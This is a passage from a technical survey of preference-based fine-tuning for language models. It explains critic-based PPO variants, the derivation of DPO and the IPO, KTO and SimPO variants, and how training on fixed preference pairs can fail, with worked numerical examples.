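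Hou and colleagues also tried replacing the critic with a running mean of each prompt's last eight rewards. That run scored 79.8% on AIME, no better than the 80.4% of the model it started from. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a moving average beat PPO.

SAO's critic gets extensive pretraining and two updates for each policy update, and its attention layers stay frozen because updating them made training unstable. *Li²SAO* (2026) reproduced the method without the large-scale pretraining and found that it lagged behind GRPO early on because the critic's first predictions were poor. Once those predictions improved, the critic helped assign credit over long series of tool calls. On single-turn reasoning, it added little over using one baseline for the whole answer, much as Ahmadian and colleagues would predict.

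Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, looked for the causes of instability in critic-based training. They took 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so that any failure to approach a perfect score would expose a fault in the method. Standard PPO collapsed even with $\lambda = 1$. Their recipe, BPCO, makes these changes:

- **Clipping by absolute change.** The limit applies to how far a token's probability moves, not to its ratio. A rare token can then gain probability faster than PPO's 20% per batch.
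- **Bounded predictions.** If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value model's outputs must too. An ordinary output layer strayed outside this range and made training unstable.
- **Real outcomes as targets.** The value model learns from the final reward, never from its own earlier predictions.
- **No rescaling of advantages.** As the policy nears a perfect score, real advantages shrink. Dividing by their standard deviation blows the remaining noise back up.
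- **A $\lambda$ that depends on length.** For an answer of $L$ tokens, $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha L)$. The last TD error then has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ in the first token's advantage, however long the answer is.

With a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95, that weight is almost zero in long answers. Qi and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.4$, which keeps it at about 8%, and Hou and colleagues use $\alpha = 1.5$, which raises it to 51%.

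On about 40,000 problems, with answers of up to 24,000 tokens, BPCO outperformed Dr. GRPO. Both used the same number of answers per iteration, but BPCO drew one per prompt and Dr. GRPO drew 16, so BPCO covered 16 times as many prompts. Qi and colleagues also tried giving the critic the reference answer, which the policy does not receive. In the small test, this sped up learning but caused overfitting to start sooner.

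### When a critic is worth its cost

Wei and colleagues explain the disagreement between these results largely by batch size. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between a method's average gradient estimate and the true gradient, so that $c = 1$ means the method points the right way on average. Let $\nu$ be the variance of the estimate from one trajectory, divided by the squared length of the average estimate. For a batch of $B$ trajectories, they derive

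$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\hat g_B, g)] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu / B}}$$

A bigger batch reduces the noise, but it can't raise the cosine above $c$. Suppose a bootstrapping critic has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 500$, while GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 4{,}000$. With 100 trajectories, the critic's cosine is 0.33 and GRPO's is 0.16. With 10,000, they are 0.78 and 0.85. The two are equal at about 5,700 trajectories. Longer tasks tend to have a larger $\nu$, so GRPO needs a bigger batch to match the critic.

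Results from over 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, are mostly consistent with this. Wei and colleagues gave PPO and GRPO the same two-sided mask, so the methods differed mainly in how they estimated advantages. On mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO led by 2 to 3 points with batches of 4 and 16 answers, while GRPO led or tied with batches of 1,024 or more. For command-line agents, PPO led by up to 6 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048.

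Compute use followed the same pattern. On the command-line tasks, PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With batches of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computation. The agent results come from one training run per setting, and the critics had access to the hidden tests that decided the reward, so a critic may help less in other projects.

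One result from simulated control tasks supports Ahmadian and colleagues' doubts about bootstrapping. At every batch size, a critic used only as a baseline ($\lambda = 1$) scored within 0.004 of a critic with light bootstrapping. GRPO overtook the critic most often when bootstrapping was heavy.

### What open models use

Developers of open models haven't settled on one recipe. Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba used GSPO for the Qwen3 models in 2025. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes training with CISPO. The importance weight had an upper limit and a lower limit of zero, so the weight of a token that had become very unlikely could shrink to almost nothing. Agent training for the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 used SAO, which includes a value model.

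These recipes are used mainly for reasoning, coding and agent tasks, where a program can often check the result. Hou and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to smaller models, shorter answers or ordinary RLHF, which Ahmadian and colleagues studied.

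## Direct preference optimisation: the same objective without sampling

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no sampling during training because there is a formula for the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective. *Direct Preference Optimization* uses that formula to turn the loss for training a reward model into a loss for training the policy.

### A formula for the best policy

The derivation deals with one prompt at a time, so the formulas in this section write $\pi(y)$ for $\pi(y \mid x)$ and $r(y)$ for $r(x,y)$. For a single prompt, the whole objective is one average over the policy's answers:

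$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \right]$$

For now, let $\pi$ be any probability distribution over answers, whether or not a particular network could produce it. Since $r = \beta \log \exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)} \right]$$

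The denominator is the reference policy's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. These products don't generally add up to one, so they aren't probabilities yet. Dividing them by their sum, the partition function $Z(x)$, makes them so:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

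Now replace the denominator with $Z(x)\,\pi^*(y)$, and the objective splits in two:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The maximum value is therefore $\beta \log Z(x)$, and only $\pi^*$ reaches it. *Direct Preference Optimization* credits this result to earlier work.

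In the three-answer example with $\beta = 1$, the calculation takes one line per answer:

| Answer | Reference probability | exp(reward) | Product | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2.718 | 1.359 | 0.433 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.000 | 0.300 | 0.096 |
| C | 0.2 | 7.389 | 1.478 | 0.471 |
| **Sum** | 1 | | 3.137 | 1 |

The maximum value of the objective is log 3.137 = 1.143. The split form also gives the right value for other policies. The divergence of the reference policy from $\pi^*$ is 0.243, so its objective is 1.143 − 0.243 = 0.9. For a policy that always answers C, the divergence is 0.753 and the objective is 0.39.

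At the optimum, every answer has the same penalised reward. For A it is 1 − log(0.433/0.5), for B it is 0 − log(0.096/0.3), and for C it is 2 − log(0.471/0.2). All three equal 1.143. If one answer had a higher penalised reward than another, moving a little probability from the lower one to the higher one would raise the objective, so the policy wouldn't be optimal.

We can't use this formula directly for a real language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too many terms to compute.

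### From the policy back to the reward

DPO avoids computing $Z(x)$ by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

So if we know the optimal policy for some reward function, we know the reward of every answer, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. The first term, written for any policy $\pi_\theta$, is the implicit reward:

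$$\hat r_\theta(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

For the optimal policy in the table, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −0.143, −1.143 and 0.857. Each is 1.143 below the true reward, so the implicit rewards of C and A differ by exactly 1, as their true rewards do.

Differences are all that the Bradley–Terry model needs. Both answers in a preference pair belong to the same prompt, so they have the same $Z(x)$, and it disappears when we subtract one reward from the other:

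$$r(y_w) - r(y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

The right-hand side contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Putting it into the Bradley–Terry formula, with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and taking the negative log-likelihood of people's choices gives the DPO loss, an average over the preference pairs in a dataset $D$:

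$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\bigg[\log \sigma\bigg(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\bigg)\bigg]$$

This is the reward model's loss from the first section, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. Training is ordinary binary classification, in which the model predicts which of two answers a person chose.

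Writing the reward this way doesn't rule out any preferences that the Bradley–Terry model could express. Two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that each family of such functions contains exactly one implicit reward, as long as the reference policy gives every answer some probability. Its partition function equals 1 because the policy's probabilities must add up to one.

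The loss for each pair depends on four log-probabilities, one for each answer under the policy and under the reference policy. Suppose the chosen answer has a log-probability of −40 under the policy and −42 under the reference policy, and the rejected answer has −35 and −34. The log-ratios are 2 and −1, so the gap between them is 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is −log σ(0.3), or 0.55. At the start of training the two models are identical, so every gap is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69.

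### The gradient beside REINFORCE's

The derivative of $-\log \sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and the reference policy is frozen, so the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[ \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_l) - \hat r_\theta(y_w)\big)\, \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

For comparison, REINFORCE with a baseline climbs

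$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The REINFORCE and DPO gradients both consist of score functions multiplied by weights. REINFORCE samples answers from the current policy, and the sign of $r - b$ determines whether a step pushes an answer's probability up or down. DPO takes its answers from the dataset $D$ and uses the preference labels instead, pushing the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. If the two answers begin with the same 100 tokens, the score functions for those tokens cancel exactly, so only later tokens contribute to the gradient.

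The size of the push is $\beta$ times the probability that the implicit reward gives to the wrong choice. This probability is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training. It approaches 0 when the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, and 1 when it ranks the pair incorrectly by a wide margin. For the pair with the gap of 3, it is σ(−0.3), or 0.43. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

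The resemblance is closer still if we compare DPO with RLOO, using two samples per prompt and the KL penalty folded into the reward. For answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, with true rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ and implicit rewards $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$, the RLOO update is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r_1 - r_2) - (\hat r_1 - \hat r_2)\big]\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2)\big)$$

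If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the DPO update, averaged over their choices, is

$$\beta\big[\sigma(r_1 - r_2) - \sigma(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2)\big]\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2)\big)$$

Both updates are zero when the implicit rewards differ by the same amount as the true ones, and otherwise they have the same direction. In the example, 73% of people choose C over A and 27% choose A. At the optimal policy, each choice of C raises C with a weight of 0.27 and each choice of A lowers C with a weight of 0.73, so the two effects cancel.

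### Where the rollouts went

A policy gradient method has to search for the optimum by sampling. The closed form makes this search unnecessary by giving the ratio that any two answers should end up with:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\, \exp\left(\frac{r(y_w) - r(y_l)}{\beta}\right)$$

In the example, C should be 0.4 × 2.718 = 1.09 times as likely as A, and B should be 0.6 × 0.368 = 0.22 times as likely as A. Those two ratios determine the whole policy, because the three probabilities must add up to one. The reward differences come from the comparisons, since a 73% preference for C over A means a difference of 1. This calculation doesn't require samples from the policy being trained, and the target ratio for a pair of answers is the same whoever wrote them.

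With three possible answers, a few kinds of comparison determine the whole policy. A real dataset may have only one pair of answers per prompt, so the network has to generalise from those pairs to all the answers it could write.

*Direct Preference Optimization* compared DPO with PPO on a task where the true reward was known. GPT-2-large continued the openings of film reviews, and the reward was a classifier's rating of how positive the text was. The training data had four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, giving six preference pairs per opening. Across 22 training runs with several methods and settings, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO used the classifier itself as its reward. Both methods have the same objective, so PPO must have fallen short of the optimum. However, the task suited DPO because the fine-tuned starting model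 had written all the continuations and the classifier labelled them without noise.

### What DPO saves

DPO probably saves the most time by not generating answers during training. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) attributes the slowness of RLHF largely to sampling. A model generates an answer one token at a time, with a pass through the network for each token, but it can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in a stored answer in a single pass. With DPO, InstructGPT would not have needed to sample the 256,000 answers used in its PPO stage.

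DPO also needs no separate reward model or value model. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, count four models in memory for classic RLHF and two for DPO. Because the answers and the reference policy never change, the software can compute the reference log-probabilities once, store them and remove the reference policy from memory, leaving only the policy being trained. PPO can't do this because it samples new answers during training.

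Lambert says that storing these numbers halves peak memory. Removing one of two equally large models could save no more than that, and a measurement in *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) suggests that the saving is often smaller. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight H100 GPUs with an ordinary implementation of DPO and with their own method, which has no reference policy. Their method used about 10% less memory per GPU and took about 20% less time. A rough calculation explains the memory figure. With the Adam optimiser and mixed precision, a model in training takes about 16 bytes per parameter for its weights, gradients and optimiser state, and a frozen copy takes about 2, or a ninth of the total. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the frozen copy still takes 70 to 140 GB, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

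The saving in tuning is less certain. DPO removes PPO's clipping range, $\lambda$ and value loss, which leaves mainly $\beta$, the learning rate and the choice of data. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports good results with almost no tuning, using a default $\beta$ of 0.1 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. But Lambert recalls that after the paper's release in May 2023, people took a while to find suitable data and the surprisingly low learning rates that DPO needs. Zephyr-β, the first popular model to use DPO, appeared that October. Meng and colleagues found tuning crucial for all the offline methods they tried, including DPO. DPO's simplicity has still made it popular, and Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with it or a variant of it.

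The stored answers still have to be generated before training, and the standard recipe is to sample them from the reference policy and have people compare them. *Direct Preference Optimization* also reused existing data. Its summarisation pairs came from a different but similarly trained model, and its dialogue pairs came from an unknown one. No suitable reference policy existed for dialogue, so the researchers made one by fine-tuning a model on the preferred answers.

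Newer datasets often use no human labels. In one of their setups, Meng and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the model they were about to train and used a separate model to pick the best and worst, so preparing the data still required a reward model. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, according to Lambert, the chosen answers came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. With DPO, developers generate the answers once, before training rather than during it, and can reuse them for any number of runs.

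### What the derivation assumes

DPO and RLHF have the same optimum only under certain conditions.

DPO's loss for the policy assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. RLHF usually makes the same assumption, but only when training the reward model, which a developer could replace with an answer checker. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) calls the assumption unreasonable for data pooled from many raters. Suppose a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

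The network must also be able to represent the optimal policy, since the closed form was derived by optimising over all possible distributions. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF reach the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions, the optimisation is exact, and the network can represent the optimum. If the network can't represent the optimum, the two methods can reach different policies. For example, if a network is forced to give A and B equal probabilities, the best policy it can represent under the RLHF objective answers C 54% of the time. Minimising the DPO loss over pairs drawn from the reference policy gives 48%, and a different mix of pairs would change the DPO figure.

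The preference data must cover the answers that matter. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, point out that the DPO loss depends on the policy only through the log-ratio gap within each pair. If the dataset compared only A with C, the loss would set their ratio to 1.09 but would not constrain the probability of B, so a policy that answered B 90% of the time could have the same loss as the optimal one. Training starts from the reference policy and wouldn't normally produce such a policy.

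Finally, each prompt must lead to a single decision, with the whole answer as one action, so that both answers have the same partition function. Answers to two different prompts would have different partition functions, which wouldn't cancel, and a similar problem arises when an environment writes part of the text. Xiao and colleagues note that treating the answer as one action also means that DPO, like REINFORCE, can penalise a whole chain of reasoning for one mistake.

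These conditions rarely hold exactly, and training on fixed pairs can go wrong in several ways when they don't.

### IPO: a limit on how far to push

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), by Azar and colleagues, keeps the KL-penalised objective but drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and changes the reward. Hu and colleagues define this reward as the probability that people prefer an answer to one drawn from the reference policy. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) presents DPO and IPO as cases of one objective that rewards an increasing function of the preference probability. For DPO, this function is the inverse of σ, which turns a probability into a Bradley–Terry reward difference. IPO is named after the function it uses, the identity, which leaves the probability unchanged.

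The same steps as before, with this reward, lead to a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

The difference matters most when people nearly all agree. For a single pair on its own, if a share $p$ of people prefer the first answer, DPO aims for a log-ratio gap of $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and IPO for a gap of $\frac{1}{\beta}\big(p - \frac{1}{2}\big)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the targets are:

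| Share who prefer the first answer | DPO's target gap | IPO's target gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 73% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5.0 |

When all the labels for a pair favour the same answer, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) gives this as the motive for IPO. The case is common, because a pair with only one label looks unanimous. IPO would still widen the earlier pair's gap of 3, but only to 5. The same paper adds that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, not how far either probability moves from the reference policy's.

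### KTO: single answers instead of pairs

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, such as a thumbs-up from a user. With just one answer, the partition term has nothing to cancel against. Ethayarajh and colleagues don't try to compute it. They compare the answer's log-ratio $\ell = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ with a reference point $z_0$, the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. In the simplest version, the loss is

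$$1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\ell - z_0)\big) \text{ for a good answer}, \qquad 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \ell)\big) \text{ for a bad one}$$

The divergence $z_0$ is the average log-ratio of the policy's own answers. A good answer therefore has to gain more probability, relative to the reference policy, than the policy's typical answer does. Measuring $z_0$ properly would require sampling from the policy, so KTO uses a biased estimate that takes little compute. It pairs each prompt in a batch with the answer to another prompt, averages the log-ratios and replaces a negative result with zero.

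KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and become less sensitive to changes further from it. Similarly, KTO's gradient shrinks towards zero when an answer's log-ratio is extreme in either direction, whereas DPO's stays at almost full strength when the policy has a pair badly wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this protects the policy from mislabelled data, but concede that it could also make KTO ignore examples that are hard but correct.

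In experiments judged by GPT-4, KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. One test used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and gave KTO only one answer per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%. KTO's answers beat the reference answers 63% of the time, and DPO's 60%. The test shows that KTO can work without paired answers, but the margins of error, nearly 4 points each, are too large to show that it is better than DPO.

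### SimPO: no reference policy

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) removes the reference policy from the loss. Its implicit reward is the average log-probability per token, multiplied by $\beta$, and the chosen answer has to lead by a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\bigg[\log \sigma\bigg(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l) - \gamma\bigg)\bigg]$$

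Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Meng and colleagues wanted the training reward to match the quantity that guides generation, which does not involve the reference policy. DPO's reward does not match it. Under DPO, the pair from earlier is correctly ordered because the policy has moved towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. But the log-probabilities are −40 for the chosen answer and −35 for the rejected one, so the policy still makes the rejected answer about 150 times as likely. If both answers are 50 tokens long, SimPO's averages are −0.8 and −0.7. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the loss is a high 1.46.

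Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, only about half of the training pairs had a higher average log-probability for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. Some of this follows from the KL penalty. In the three-answer example with $\beta = 2$, 73% of people prefer C to A, but the optimal policy gives C only 0.66 times the probability of A because the reference policy strongly favours A.

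SimPO drops the reference policy, and its loss is not derived from a KL-penalised objective, so a low learning rate and varied data have to keep the policy from drifting. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse in well-tuned runs but accept that it could happen. Length normalisation accounts for much of SimPO's performance. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own, one SimPO model scored 21.5%, compared with 15.1% for DPO. The SimPO score fell to 16.8% without the margin and to 11.9% without length normalisation.

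These are win rates in percent on the same benchmark, corrected for answer length. In the "base" setups, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned a base model themselves and used an existing preference dataset. In the "instruct" setups, they started from a released chat model and collected new answers from it.

| Setup | Before | DPO | IPO | KTO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 8.4 | 15.1 | 11.8 | 13.1 | 21.5 |
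| Mistral 7B, instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 20.3 | 24.5 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 6.2 | 18.2 | 14.4 | 14.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 35.6 | 33.1 | 44.7 |

SimPO scores highest throughout, but its own inventors ran the comparison. DPO beats KTO in all four rows, contrary to what KTO's inventors found with other models and data. Lambert considers the choice among these algorithms far less important than the starting model and the data. The table fits that view: switching from the base to the instruct setup of Llama 3 raises DPO's score by 22 points, while switching the loss within a row changes the score by at most 12.

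## How training on fixed preference pairs goes wrong

When DPO trains a policy on a finite set of preference pairs, the policy can drift towards answers that appear in none of the pairs, give preferred answers less often, get worse with further training, or move away from the reference policy without limit.

### An answer that nobody compared

In the three-answer example, A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 0 and 2. Suppose the dataset compares only A and B. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss is lowest when A is (0.5/0.3) × 2.718 = 4.53 times as likely as B. C doesn't appear in the loss at all, so these two policies have the same loss:

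| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.433 | 0.096 | 0.471 |
| Policy 2 | 0.082 | 0.018 | 0.900 |

Policy 1 is optimal, but only because C is a good answer. If C's reward were −10, both policies would still minimise the loss, and policy 2's average reward would be about −8.9.

The starting point and the network therefore determine where training ends up. If each answer had its own logit, DPO would raise A's, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. Starting from the reference policy, the probabilities would end at 0.68 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.17 for C, which is harmless. In a real network, all answers share parameters, so a step that separates A from B also changes C's logit, and no training example constrains the direction of that change.

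*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) showed this drift in a small recurrent network that chose one of three actions at each step. The network was trained on a single preference between two sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC, a similar method with a hinge loss, all made both sequences less likely and moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the pair.

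RLHF would have no comparisons involving C either, but its reward model would still have to score C, and the KL penalty would apply whenever the policy sampled C. If the reward model scored A at 1 and B at 0, it would have to mistakenly score C at 4.3 before the best policy answered C 90% of the time. DPO can produce policy 2 without an error like this.

### What the data must cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this difference into a theorem about coverage. They assume that the stored answers come from the reference policy, and measure coverage by the smallest constant $C$ for which

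$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

Global coverage requires this for every possible policy $\pi$, while local coverage requires it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. DPO needs global coverage for any guarantee, but RLHF needs only local coverage. If the learned reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference policy's answers, both methods fall short of the optimum by at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, but $C$ can be far smaller for local coverage.

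Global coverage is an extreme requirement because it must hold for every possible policy, including one that always gives the answer the reference policy is least likely to give. If the reference policy is GPT-2, there are more than $10^{112}$ possible 24-token answers, so the least likely one has a probability below $10^{-112}$ and the global $C$ exceeds $10^{112}$. DPO's guarantee is then worthless in practice, although DPO may still do well.

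Song and colleagues use another three-answer case to prove that DPO needs global coverage. The reference policy gives the third answer a probability of zero, so the data never include it. Suppose DPO learns the other two rewards almost perfectly, with both implicit rewards 0.1 too low. With $\beta = 1$, the probabilities of the two covered answers add up to $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.905, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third answer, which makes the KL divergence from the reference policy infinite. A real language model gives every answer some probability, so the divergence would be finite but could still be very large.

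RLHF rules this out with a short argument. The reference policy pays no penalty, so the optimal policy's extra reward must at least cover its own penalty. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the extra reward is at most $2R$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{RLHF}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

DPO's derivation starts from the same penalty, which is an average over the policy's own answers. DPO training never samples those answers, so it compares the policy with the reference policy only on the stored ones.

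Under the theorem, RLHF still relies on the assumption that the local $C$ is small. A policy can have a modest average divergence from the reference policy and still make a few answers enormously more likely than the reference policy does, in which case the local $C$ is large too.

Song and colleagues' remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples from the policy. These samples need no labels or scores. With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries, HyPO reduced the divergence from DPO's 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. PPO still had a higher win rate in comparable experiments. Unlike DPO, HyPO has to sample from the policy during training, but it still needs no reward model or value model.

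Besides coverage, DPO and RLHF can differ in how accurately they learn from the same number of comparisons. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) constructs a task where the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order $d/n$. A reward model fitted with a limit on the number of features it uses reduces this to about $k \log d / n$. For 5 relevant features out of 1,000, the second figure is about 29 times smaller, ignoring constants. The paper also finds that RLHF may do worse than DPO if the policy network can represent the optimal policy but the reward model can't represent the true reward.

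### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss falls whenever the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' log-ratios grows, so it can fall even while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability drops more. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the preferred answers' average log-probability while the loss improves. The displacement is benign if the lost probability moves to equally good answers and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

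A simplified model shows how it happens. A language model computes each token's logit by multiplying a hidden vector, which represents the text so far, with a vector for that token. Suppose these vectors have just one component, which is −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". We train the model to prefer "No" to "Never", changing only the hidden vector. The gradient moves it in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is −1 − (−2) = +1. After a total movement of 2, the probabilities are:

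| Token | Change in logit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (rejected) | −4 | 0.15 | 0.006 |
| No (preferred) | −2 | 0.80 | 0.225 |
| Yes | +2 | 0.05 | 0.769 |

Suppose a model is trained on a preference pair in which "No" is preferred to "Never". Before training, "No" was 5 times as likely as "Never". It is now 39 times as likely, so the loss has improved. But the direction that separates "No" from "Never" also points towards "Yes", so the model now usually answers "Yes".

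Razin and colleagues observed this in real models trained on one prompt with one-token answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama 3 8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" took its place. Pairs of similar tokens are more dangerous because subtracting one token's vector from the other's removes what the two have in common.

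The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had chat models write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, then used DPO to train them to refuse. The models already refused often, so for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. After training, Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The training aimed only at refusals, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

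### Displacement is not always a fault

In the three-answer example, people prefer A to B, yet the optimal policy lowers A's probability from 0.5 to 0.43 because C is better than both. Lowering the preferred answer's probability can therefore be part of improving the policy.

Rafailov and colleagues give another reason to expect preferred answers to become less likely during training. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred answers, so these resemble its own samples. The average log-ratio over the reference policy's samples is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is zero when the two policies match and negative otherwise. In their summarisation experiments, win rates rose at first as preferred answers became less likely, and declined only later. Song and colleagues object that preferred and rejected answers usually come from the same source, so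 the preferred ones alone shouldn't look like typical samples.

An answer's total log-probability can also be misleading, because a few tokens account for much of the fall. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO. Most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the largest drop in an answer was typically about 10, which makes that token about 22,000 times less likely. One such token lowers the whole answer's probability by the same factor, even if the rest of the text is as likely as before. This helps explain why DPO can improve a model's writing while making the preferred answers less likely.

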